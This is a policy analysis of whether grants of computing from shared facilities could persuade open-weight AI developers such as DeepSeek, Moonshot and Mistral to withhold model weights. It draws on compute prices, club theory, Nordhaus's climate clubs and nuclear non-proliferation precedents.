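A developer gains by accepting if

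*V* + *B* > *R* + *C*

- *V* is the computing it receives, valued at what that computing is worth to this developer.
- *B* covers the other benefits, such as skilled colleagues, data, standing with governments, and access to the facility's own models.
- *R* is what the developer expects to gain from open release, compared with its next-best plan.
- *C* is the cost of the facility's rules, including inspections, delays for testing, and the risk of exposing its methods.

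The next-best plan is usually to sell hosted access. A company that would earn nearly as much from hosted access as from releasing weights has a small *R*, even if its open models are very popular. *R* also covers every model under the promise for as long as the promise lasts, whereas *V* stops when the grant ends. A developer that receives one year of computing in return for five years of restraint should count all five years in *R*.

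If a company can rent as many chips as it wants, *V* can't exceed the market price. Suppose chips rent for $2.95 an hour. If the company had a use for another chip worth $5 an hour, it would already have rented one, so a free chip would only save it $2.95 an hour. If its remaining ideas are worth $1 an hour, a free chip is worth $1 an hour. This limit doesn't apply to a company that can't rent chips because of export controls or shortages. It may have uses worth $5 or $10 an hour that it can't pursue, and the grant would be worth that much to it.

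### What a year of computing is worth

A grant of 10,000 H100-equivalents for a year provides 87.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 8,760), worth about $175 million at an assumed $2 an hour. At the latest H100 price, $2.95 an hour on 28 November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026), the grant is worth about $258 million.

Other measures of the rental price give different results. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median of 36 advertised rates was considerably higher than an index of completed rentals. The price also changes quickly. 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reported that it rose by 22% in the month to 7 September on Ornn, a platform for trading computing. One-year contracts are the most similar to a grant, but the most recent figure for them, from SemiAnalysis'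 *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), dates from March.

| Price measure | Dollars per chip-hour | Value of 10,000 chips for a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, October 2025 | 1.70 | $149 million |
| One-year contracts, March 2026 | 2.35 | $206 million |
| Ornn, 7 September 2026 | 3.28 | $287 million |
| Completed rentals, 16 October 2026 | 2.74 | $240 million |
| Median advertised rate, mid-October 2026 | 3.53 | $309 million |
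| Implied rental price, 28 November 2026 | 2.95 | $258 million |

Buyers cannot always get chips at the quoted price. SemiAnalysis reported in early 2026 that providers had sold out of every type of chip for short-term rental, so a guaranteed block would have been worth more than its price even to a rich American company. More recently, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Nobody can predict the market that a facility opening in 2028 will face, and the same grant could be very valuable one year and amount to only a modest discount the next.

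The value of an offer also depends on the kind of chip. Nvidia's newer B200 cost $9.52 an hour in late November. If the facility counted each B200 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, a grant of 10,000 units would be 4,000 B200s, which would cost about $334 million to rent for a year. Developers would pay that premium because the newer chips suit large models better, so they would care which chips they got, and an offer that only specifies H100-equivalents leaves that out.

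Computing does not appear to be much more expensive in China, although export controls limit the supply of the best chips there. Yicai Global's *Shanghai Metals Market Launches Computing Power Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a price of 16.535 yuan per card-hour on 20 November, or about $2.36 at an assumed seven yuan to the dollar. The index is a poor guide to the cost of training a frontier model, though. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *Launch of the "SMM Computing Power Rental Composite Price Index"* (2026), it converts several chips into H100 units, including the older A100, Huawei's Ascend 910B and the RTX 4090, a gaming card. Gaming cards can't be combined into the equivalent of one large H100 cluster. The low price suggests that a Chinese developer would value small amounts of general-purpose computing at roughly what a European one would. But the Chinese developer probably can't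 buy a large undivided block of recent chips, and the cap would not apply to that part of the offer.

### Who accepts and who refuses

Four invented developers show how differently the same grant of 10,000 chips can look. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Developer | *V* | *B* | *R* | *C* | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells hosted access only | 258 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 248 |
| Open-weight start-up that can rent chips but has little money | 156 | 30 | 100 | 40 | 46 |
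| Open-weight company that cannot buy enough chips | 526 | 20 | 300 | 150 | 96 |
| Rich company that publishes models to undercut its rivals | 258 | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | −782 |

A company that sells only hosted access would gain the most from accepting, because it gives up nothing by agreeing not to release its weights. It would sign immediately, and the facility would spend $258 million without preventing any release.

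The start-up would have rented 4,000 chips anyway. It values those at the market price and the other 6,000 at only $1 an hour, so the whole grant is worth $156 million to it. It still accepts, but a smaller grant would be a better use of the facility's money. With 4,000 chips, the start-up would almost break even, with $133 million in benefits and $140 million in costs.

The company that lacks chips values each hour of computing at $6, about twice the market price. Its cost of compliance is the highest of the four because it has to bring valuable methods to machines that foreign governments control. It accepts only if it trusts that its access will last. Suppose it must keep its promise even if a political dispute ends that access. If it puts the chance of such a loss above about 18%, the expected value of the grant falls below $430 million and it refuses.

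To win over the rich company, the facility would have to raise its offer to about 40,000 chips for a year, assuming the company would otherwise have rented that many. That is nearly all the computing that the EU and its member states could offer for training in the first phase of the gigafactories. Whether the real holdouts resemble this company or the one that lacks chips depends on their capacity and their reasons for publishing.

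### Computing is used up

A chip can train only one developer's model at a time. If a facility has 100,000 chips, five recipients can have 20,000 each, worth $517 million a year at the November price. Twenty recipients get 5,000 each, worth $129 million. The start-up in the table above would still accept the smaller share, because its benefits would slightly exceed its costs (about $142 million against $140 million), but the company that lacks chips would refuse it.

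James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) analyzes goods that a group can share but that lose value to each member as the group grows, such as a swimming pool. Each newcomer pays part of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club should stop admitting people once the extra crowding would harm existing members more than the newcomer's payment would help them.

A computing facility becomes crowded once it is fully booked. A country that pays for additional chips does little harm, since it adds capacity. A developer in the exchange contributes only a promise not to release its weights, so everything it uses comes out of what the paying members could have had. Those members must value the promise enough to make up for the lost computing, and each additional recipient makes that harder.

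Pooling still has an advantage if members take turns. Twenty recipients could each use all 100,000 chips for about 18 days a year, instead of 5,000 chips all year. A developer would get the same number of chip-hours but could attempt a training run that needs many chips at once. A facility could also share its finished models with every member, though answering members' requests would still take chips.

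### Every capable developer has to accept

An offer that most developers accept may still fail. Suppose five developers could each publish a dangerous model, and each accepts independently with probability 0.8. The chance that all five accept is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. With ten developers it falls to 11%. For a 90% chance that all five accept, the facility would need an offer that each accepts with probability of about 0.98.

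In practice, developers would not decide independently. If Beijing told the four Chinese developers what to do, they would act as one, and the odds would be better or worse depending mostly on a single government. The calculation also treats every refusal as equally bad, but if the developer that refuses is a year behind the others, the agreement still delays open access to the most capable models by a year.

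Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Jack Hirshleifer's *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) introduced the term with the example of a low-lying round island where each landowner builds a dike along one stretch of coast. The lowest dike determines how much of the island floods. Hirshleifer concluded that people underprovide such goods less than they do ordinary public goods, because landowners who skimp flood their own land too and can't rely on a neighbour's higher dike.

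That reason for optimism is weaker here. A developer that publishes a dangerous model may suffer somewhat from the attacks that follow, but it keeps the commercial benefit while the harm is spread across the world. It is more like a landowner who earns money by digging sand out of the dike. The last developer to sign also has a strong bargaining position. If four have accepted and their restraint is worthless without the fifth, the fifth can demand much more than 10,000 chips, so every developer has a reason to wait in the hope of being last.

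### A stronger developer has more to release

Using the facility improves a developer's models, which makes them more valuable to publish, so the grant itself raises *R*. Suppose a year at the facility raises the value of open release for the company that lacks chips from $300 million to $500 million. When the company considers whether to renew, the right-hand side is $650 million and the left-hand side is still $546 million. It would be better off leaving and publishing, even though it was right to join.

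A deposit of more than $104 million would close that gap if the company forfeited it for publishing the weights after leaving. A larger grant would also close the gap, but it would strengthen the company further and make the next renewal more expensive. Keeping the weights on the facility's machines is a more lasting solution, though the company would count it as a higher *C* from the start.

### Nordhaus's climate club

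Climate economists have studied a similar problem for longer, and their results on voluntary agreements are discouraging. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, explains that without penalties or rewards, stable coalitions tend to have only two or three members. Each new member raises the emissions cuts the group asks for, which gives every member a stronger reason to leave and benefit from the others' cuts. In his simplest model, ten identical countries settle into five pairs, with an average carbon price a fifth of the efficient level.

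His remedy is a club whose members agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. To test the idea, he built a model of 15 regions, including the United States, the EU, China and India, each of which joins only if membership makes it richer. He combined four carbon prices ($12.50, $25, $50 and $100 a ton) with eleven tariff rates, from zero to 10%. For each of the 44 combinations, a computer searched for a coalition that no group of regions would want to change, by repeatedly picking regions at random and checking whether they would gain by joining or leaving.

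With no tariff, no region joined the club at any carbon price. At $12.50 or $25 a ton, a tariff of only 2% or 3% brought in nearly every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, the club collapsed at all but the highest tariffs, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target, while the penalty for staying out does not change.

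Nordhaus works through the American decision for a $25 carbon price, with all the other rich countries already in the club:

| Tariff on outsiders | US gain if it joins | US gain if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$1.2 billion a year | $7.0 billion a year | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion a year | −$8.6 billion a year | $44.1 billion |

The tariff raises the United States' gain from joining, relative to staying out, by $52.3 billion a year. Of that, $15.6 billion is the loss it would suffer as an outsider, and $36.7 billion is what it gains from the tariffs it charges non-members. Most of the incentive in this example is therefore a reward, but outsiders pay for it. As more regions join, the reward shrinks and the cost of staying out grows.

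### Can rewards do the same without penalties?

Nordhaus found that no region joins at a zero tariff, but he offered regions no reward for joining either, so the result doesn't show that rewards fail. In the acceptance condition, a penalty for refusing would add to the left-hand side, so a $100 million penalty would have the same effect on a developer's decision as a $100 million grant.

Threats and rewards have different effects on the facility's budget. The members of Nordhaus's climate club charge no tariffs once everyone has joined, so a successful threat costs almost nothing. A successful reward has to be given to everyone who accepts. Giving 10,000 chips to each of five developers would cost $1.3 billion a year at the November price, for as long as the members wanted restraint. A reward also has to grow with *R*. The climate club failed at $100 a ton because the penalty stayed the same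 while the cost of cooperating rose. As models became more valuable to publish, a fixed grant would fail for the same reason.

Nordhaus also ruled out payments between members, because he thinks they destabilise agreements. If three regions gain 300 by cooperating and split it equally, two of them can form a majority and propose 110 each, leaving 80 for the third. The third can then tempt one of them away with a better offer, so no division is stable. A shared facility whose members vote every year on how to divide the chips would have the same problem. Contracts that fix each recipient's share for the whole term and give recipients no vote would mostly avoid it.

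A penalty for publishing weights would be hard to design. Nordhaus rejected tariffs based on the carbon content of imports, partly because they miss most emissions. For example, the United States exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates, so a tariff on its electricity would have little effect. A tax on openly released models would miss even more, since users download them for free. Governments would have to penalise something else, such as the developer's paid services or its country's trade in general. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but China probably would, and he warned that a club of this kind could damage the world trading system. Cutting off chips, the penalty that Belfield and others prefer, would also hurt the countries that sell them, whereas Nordhaus chose tariffs because they benefit the countries that impose them.

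Even a working penalty would probably not be enough by itself. Across the 40 simulations with a tariff, an average region joined 68% of the time and China 63%. With a $50 carbon price and a 6% tariff, the climate club gained $228 billion a year even though two regions stayed out. But if two capable developers stay outside an agreement on model weights, most of the benefit is lost. Penalties are more promising when combined with computing, so that neither has to be very large. The rich company in the table would need $782 million in extra inducement, which is a great deal to provide in computing, but losing access to a few large markets might cost it most of that.

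### Brundage on the missing plan

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, argues in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that the biggest obstacle to a "CERN for AI" is the lack of a detailed plan that fits the incentives of companies and countries. He favours merging the leading companies' efforts into one secure civilian project, which is far more ambitious than the exchange but raises the same question of why anyone would join.

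Most of the reasons he gives for companies to join belong under *B*. A company might expect governments to regulate it heavily or nationalise it if the industry looked reckless, and see the project as the gentler option. Its leaders might want the prestige, and some might join because they think it is right. Chipmakers and energy companies could expect new customers, though they aren't the ones that publish weights. For countries, he lists less exposure to attack, access to advanced models, better relations with other members, and influence over the project's rules. Fear of regulation is the most interesting of the company reasons because it lowers *R* instead of raising the cost of the offer. A developer that expects its government to ban open release within two years would expect to give up at most two years of releases by accepting.

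Brundage does not explain how members would commercialise what the project develops, and says he ran out of steam. Those terms matter most to a company because they determine how much of its current income it would keep. His plan therefore still lacks much of what he says is missing.

His two suggestions for getting started are more useful. One is to start small and take turns. A company commits 1% of its computing, a second matches it, and the first then raises its share to 3%, so neither takes a large risk at any one time. This works less well for weights, because a developer cannot withhold 1% of a model. It could instead start by promising to withhold only its most capable model, or to withhold weights for only six months.

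The other is an assurance contract, in which nobody's obligations begin until enough parties have signed. If a contract requires five developers to sign, none of them has to hold back while another of the five publishes. Nor can one of them profit by staying out while the others hold back, because its refusal prevents the contract from taking effect and competition continues as it is today. *R* may also be smaller, since a company that publishes mainly because its rivals do would lose much less if they all stopped together.

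Requiring all five signatures gives each developer a veto. If the contract took effect with four, the chance of success would rise from 33% to 74% under the earlier assumptions, but the fifth developer would be free to publish. As a compromise, the contract could start the inexpensive duties, such as notice and testing, at four signatures and the ban on release at five. An assurance contract also covers only the developers that exist when it is signed, so the facility would have to reserve some computing for companies that become capable later.

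## How does the computing on offer compare with what open-weight developers already have?

Whether a developer gains by accepting the offer depends largely on how many chips it can already use. The EU's gigafactories would hold at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in their first phase, and public authorities could give developers about 41,000 of them for training their own models. That would be an enormous amount for a publicly funded research group but a few per cent of what the largest companies run today. The sites will probably not open until 2028.

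### Public and private computing on one scale

In October 2025, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* put the United States' computing at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China's at 231,000, and the other G7 countries' combined total at 79,000. On those figures, the gigafactories would add almost three times as much computing as the other G7 countries had.

The count covers only clusters that researchers have found. The *Blueprint* took its national shares from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Epoch's dataset, which covers 500 systems. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's cluster figures for China as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing.

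In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* used manufacturers' sales to put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, over ten times the *Blueprint*'s three figures combined. Google alone owned about 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

China's share depends on what is counted. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the stock at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Customs records, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, suggest that about 10% of all AI computing since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. Epoch's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), which it describes as roughly a third of China's total. That implies a total of about 2 million, nearly nine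 times the *Blueprint*'s figure.

The best sources on individual companies and sites are all from Epoch AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing five American laboratories use. Epoch AI also has a page on Huawei's Horinger site and a list of large data centres that includes projections.

| Computing | H100-equivalents | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold worldwide | More than 15 million | January 2026 |
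| China, including smuggled chips | About 2 million | End of 2025 |
| OpenAI, for all purposes | 1.74 million | December 2025 |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's largest site | 1.1 million | July 2026 (projected) |
| Alibaba's Zhangbei site | 130,000 | January 2026 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | November 2026 |
| JUPITER, EuroHPC's largest machine | 24,000 | 2026 |
| All seven gigafactories, phase 1 | At least 220,000 | 2028 (planned) |
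| Public share of those, for training | About 41,000 | 2028 (planned) |
| Meta's Hyperion site | 3.7 million | January 2028 (projected) |

JUPITER has about 2% of the AI computing power of Colossus 2. It came fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, the main ranking of the world's supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU, but that ranking measures general scientific computing, and AI companies rarely enter their clusters.

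Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares sites by the electricity their computing hardware can draw. The New Carlisle site, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, ranked first in the 6 November update with about 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 with about 946. Epoch expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its tracker covers 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, so a company may have much more computing than the list shows.

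These comparisons all use chips' rated peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines one H100-equivalent as the H100's maximum rate of 8-bit operations. Huawei's chips lose more of their rated speed in practice than Nvidia's do, especially in training, so a Chinese developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips would get more usable computing from 10,000 real H100s than from the chips it already has.

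### What the delay does to the offer

In November 2025 the *Blueprint* projected five gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The first phase is now much smaller. Construction is due to start in 2027, and the sites may not open until the second half of 2028.

Private capacity keeps growing in the meantime. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world's total grew at the same rate from 15 million in January 2026, it would reach about 150 million by mid-2028. The gigafactories' 220,000 would fall from 1.5% of the total to 0.15%, and a grant of 10,000 would be the same share of the total as a grant of 1,000 was at the start of 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of slowing growth, but they are not statistically significant. Even if the total grew by only 60% a year, the gigafactories'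 share would drop below 0.5% by mid-2028.

In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips it makes for Google. At that rate, it ships as much computing power as the first phase of all the gigafactories combined in about ten days. Europe's private sites are also growing faster than its public ones. Epoch projects that Start Campus in Sines, Portugal, where Nscale installs chips for Microsoft, will grow from 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 to 470,000 in September 2027. That would be more than twice the gigafactories' combined first phase, possibly a year sooner.

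A wider group of countries could offer more. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 gigawatts of announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, compared with a projected 21 for Europe by 2031. But companies have already claimed much of this capacity. Epoch lists OpenAI as the user of the large site under construction in the Emirates.

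The delay is also a problem because developers release models much faster than governments build data centres. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. At that pace it would release about seven more models before mid-2028. Moonshot would have to withhold the weights of all of them before receiving any computing if its promise began on signing, but it could release them all if the promise began when the site opened.

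Members could avoid the wait by renting chips now and offering them to developers under the same contract. At the November price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $258 million a year. This would make the offer more credible to a developer, but it would also make it less clear why members needed to build a shared facility.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek comes closest to the invented company that cannot buy enough chips. In July 2026 a transcript of a four-hour meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* translates parts of it and notes that Liang has not confirmed the recording. But DeepSeek's reaction suggests it is genuine. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that, days after the remarks went viral, the company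 told investors it was suspending its second funding round.

Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that Liang thinks Chinese AI is six to 18 months behind the American industry, mainly because it lacks computing power, not talent. In the transcript, he reportedly said DeepSeek's allocation of Huawei chips was about 16,000, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, found this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models. For training frontier models, he estimates a ratio of eight or ten to one, which would make the Huawei chips equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 of Nvidia's. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, though nobody outside the company knows how many. Liang's hedge fund bought them early, and DeepSeek seems to keep them for its most important training runs.

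DeepSeek has ample funding. Huxiu's *DeepSeek首轮融资500亿元，梁文锋个人出资200亿元* (2026) reported in June that its first funding round would raise about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including 20 billion from Liang. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* describes a round of nearly $16 billion that included powerful state-backed institutions. Renting 10,000 H100s for a year would cost about 3.5% of the smaller sum. The grant would be worth having only because it provides chips that DeepSeek can't easily buy.

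DeepSeek is short of high-quality training data as well as chips. Liang told investors that half of his core researchers were labelling data, and that neither money nor chips determined how fast this work could expand. A shared facility might interest DeepSeek more if it also offered high-quality data, which would be part of *B* in the acceptance condition.

DeepSeek's reasons for publishing are harder to value in money. Huxiu attributes to Liang the view that closed technology builds walls while open source builds bridges, and calls openness both the company's core belief and its moat. DeepSeek loses income by publishing, because many businesses run the free models on their own machines instead of paying for its service. It has accepted that loss for years, so it will not stop publishing for an offer that only replaces the income.

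That may change as DeepSeek becomes more commercial. It has begun to look for business customers, and its investors will expect revenue to match its valuation. Liang said in the transcript that DeepSeek still has to survive as a company, and that in the worst case selling access to its models would be enough to support a listed company. Open release becomes less valuable to DeepSeek as it depends more on such sales. For now it continues to publish, and it released the weights of an updated V4-Flash at the end of July.

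Moonshot's capacity is less well known. Epoch's estimates group all Chinese buyers together, and companies say little about their hardware. For at least 40% of top models, Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no sign of which chips the developer had used.

One can still estimate what a grant would let Moonshot do. Cunningham puts the main training run of Kimi K3 at about 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, on the assumption that Moonshot used as much text as Meituan, another Chinese company, did for a similar model. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> 8-bit operations a second. If training achieves 30% of that, 10,000 of them would need

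2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.3) ≈ 4 million seconds,

or about 46 days. Experiments and later training stages take up most of a project's computing, and Cunningham thinks the final run may be a fifth or less of the total. The whole project would then take at least 230 days. A year's grant would be enough for one model on the scale of Kimi K3, with some time left over.

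The draft contract requires testing only above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By this estimate, Kimi K3's main run used about a quarter of that, so Moonshot could have published the model untested. The threshold would have to be closer to 10<sup>25</sup>.

Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in a round that valued it at $35 billion, so it too could pay for chips if it could get them. Its reasons for publishing are probably more commercial than DeepSeek's. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, and free weights are a cheap way to win users abroad. Moonshot is already discussing a further round before a stock market listing, which may push it towards models that people have to pay for. It has not changed course yet. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, as Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

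### Alibaba and Amazon

Alibaba's site at Zhangbei doubled its capacity around the turn of the year, to about 130,000 H100-equivalents. That is three times the public training capacity planned for all the gigafactories combined. The company also uses large numbers of American chips in Southeast Asia, according to AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025). Alibaba would no doubt like more of the newest chips, but a grant from a shared facility would add little to what it has.

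Alibaba has moved towards withholding weights without being offered anything in return. In September 2025 its Qwen family overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular open models. In mid-November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Alibaba rents out computing and sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to keep the weights of its strongest model private.

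Alibaba would therefore be paid to promise something it already does without payment, which is to withhold its weights. The promise would still have some value, because the company could change its mind, for example if a rival's free model began to take its customers. A small payment might be a fair price for a long commitment.

Amazon is an even clearer case of a developer that the offer could not attract. Three of its American sites held about 1.07 million H100-equivalents in June 2026, though Epoch lists Anthropic as their user. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, and anyone can download its weights. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon presented it as an American alternative to Chinese models. In Amazon's own coding test, Ergo passed 65% of the tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%.

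Amazon also earns money when customers rent its machines to run a free model, so it has less need than most developers to charge for the model itself. Free chips would be a strange offer to a company that supplies them to others. If Amazon took part, it would more naturally be as a contractor providing the computing. Ergo is well behind the frontier, so a promise covering only the most dangerous models might not affect it, and Amazon might sign one for good relations with governments.

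### Mistral and publicly funded groups

Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). If the 3,800 Nvidia chips that trained the model's public preview were H100s, a grant of 10,000 would be more than two and a half times as many. If they were B200s, which the previous section counted as 2.5 H100-equivalents each, the grant would provide about as much computing power. Either would be a real gain for a company competing with laboratories that use a million or more chips. But no export rule stops Mistral from renting chips, so the grant is worth at most the market price of renting the same chips.

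Mistral might also lose less by accepting than other open-weight companies would. AI Frontiers notes that many businesses and governments prefer open models because they can adapt them and keep their data private. Mistral could keep serving these customers, because the draft contract allows a developer to give weights to anyone who accepts the same duties. A bank or ministry could still run the model on its own machines. Mistral would lose the hobbyists, researchers and start-ups that download its models without asking, along with some of the publicity that brings in paying customers.

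The obstacle is that Mistral may already qualify for free EuroHPC time that comes without any such promise.

Even if EuroHPC's capacity were three times JUPITER's, EUROPA's 2.5% share would be only about 1,800 H100-equivalents. A grant of 10,000 would greatly expand what it could attempt. But EuroHPC gave EUROPA computing time to get an open model, so EUROPA could not accept the exchange without giving up its purpose. University groups elsewhere are in a similar position, because their funders reward publication and it advances their careers.

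| Developer | Known computing, in H100-equivalents | A grant of 10,000 would add | Latest decision on weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.07 million at three sites | 0.9% | Released Ergo |
| Alibaba | 130,000 at one site | 8% | Withheld Qwen4-Max |
| DeepSeek | About 10,000 in Huawei chips; Nvidia chips unknown | Up to 100% | Still publishes |
| Moonshot | Unknown | Enough for one model like Kimi K3 | Released Kimi K3.1 Pro |
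| Mistral | 3,800 to 9,500, used for Large 4 | 105% to 260% | Released Large 4 |
| EUROPA | Perhaps 1,800 | About 560% | Must publish |

### Whom would the offer tempt?

One would expect a grant of computing to tempt public and academic groups most, large companies least, and Chinese companies only if it gave them chips that export rules deny them. The comparison supports the first two expectations. Public groups have by far the most to gain, but they are also the least free to accept and the least likely to train a model that anyone would want to keep private. Mistral is the better prospect among European developers, because it has little computing by industry standards and decides for itself what to publish.

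The claim about Chinese companies needs more correction, because export rules deny them less computing than it implies. According to Epoch AI, American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing outside China, subject to screening against sanctions lists and limits on how they use it. The DayOne site at Nusajaya in Malaysia alone held an estimated 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, more than the planned first phase of the gigafactories, though Epoch does not name the site's users. In December 2025 the American government also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved buyers in China.

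Chinese companies can thus already buy some of what the exchange would offer in return for withholding weights. They would still lack a large, undivided block of the newest chips for a guaranteed term, and protection against changes in American policy. A European host that depends on American hardware could not promise that protection.

Chinese developers do face a shortage of AI chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* expects the shortage to become more acute as demand grows. That would make a grant in 2028 more attractive to DeepSeek than the same grant today, even as it shrank as a share of the world's total. Still, Meituan has trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters on more than 50,000 Chinese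 chips, and Cunningham thinks that 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's newer 950-class chips, available for much of a year, could support a project on the scale of Kimi K3. This would take more time, electricity and engineering than using Western chips, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

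Nobody has offered any of these developers computing in return for withholding weights, so there is no direct evidence of how they would respond. Demand for EuroHPC's computing time is a poor substitute, because applicants are seeking free access under rules that either set no conditions on weights or require openness. Even a long queue would not show how many of them would agree to withhold weights.

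Companies' behaviour in the chip market is more informative. The smuggling estimates show that Chinese buyers will take legal risks to get American chips. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus sites, rents some of its computing to Anthropic and Google, although all three build rival models. So when chips are scarce enough, developers will put valuable work on a competitor's machines, and a good enough offer may overcome their fear of exposing their methods at a shared facility. However, neither example involved a promise about releasing weights.

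American officials would have the most power over the offer to Chinese companies, since the facility's chips would be American. AI Frontiers argues that the United States should rent out computing instead of selling chips, because a provider can vet its customers and watch for prohibited training runs. The exchange would need similar control, but the article's example of using it is to stop China from renting at all. The exchange can work only if American policy falls between two extremes. If Washington lets Chinese companies buy or rent chips freely, they have little reason to promise anything in return for computing. If it blocks both, access to the shared facility would be very valuable to DeepSeek and Moonshot, but they would probably be barred from it too, unless American officials made an exception for companies that had agreed to keep their weights private.

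## Have countries given up a technology in return for shared access before?

Governments have previously accepted limits on nuclear and satellite technology in exchange for access. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives states that renounce nuclear weapons a right to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, owns a reserve of reactor fuel to reduce countries' need to make their own. Intelsat gave its members satellite service on terms that at first barred them from setting up separate systems. The NPT has the best record of the three, but mostly for reasons that don't apply to AI models.

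### The nuclear bargain

After Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, the United States began helping other countries with reactors, fuel and training. American officials expected to gain influence in return. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) quotes a 1957 report to the National Security Council, which predicted that American leadership in peaceful nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. Safeguards are the inspections and records that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

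The NPT, in force since 1970, made this a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear facilities to the IAEA. In return, Article IV guarantees their right to peaceful nuclear technology. Critics have called the article a loophole because that right can include enrichment and reprocessing, which can produce material for a bomb as well as reactor fuel.

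More than 190 countries have joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, cheated, withdrew, and tested a weapon three years later, in 2006. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while under the treaty's inspections.

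### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

The exchange would strengthen the developers it is meant to restrain, and nuclear suppliers have faced the same problem. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analyses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Recipients were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they also faced security threats. The effect extended to help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Case studies of India and Pakistan support the statistics.

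Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reached a similar result for aid from the IAEA itself in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). According to Miller, they linked the Agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium ore to spent fuel) to a higher chance that the recipient would pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. The IAEA may therefore have made it easier for countries to break the bargain it polices.

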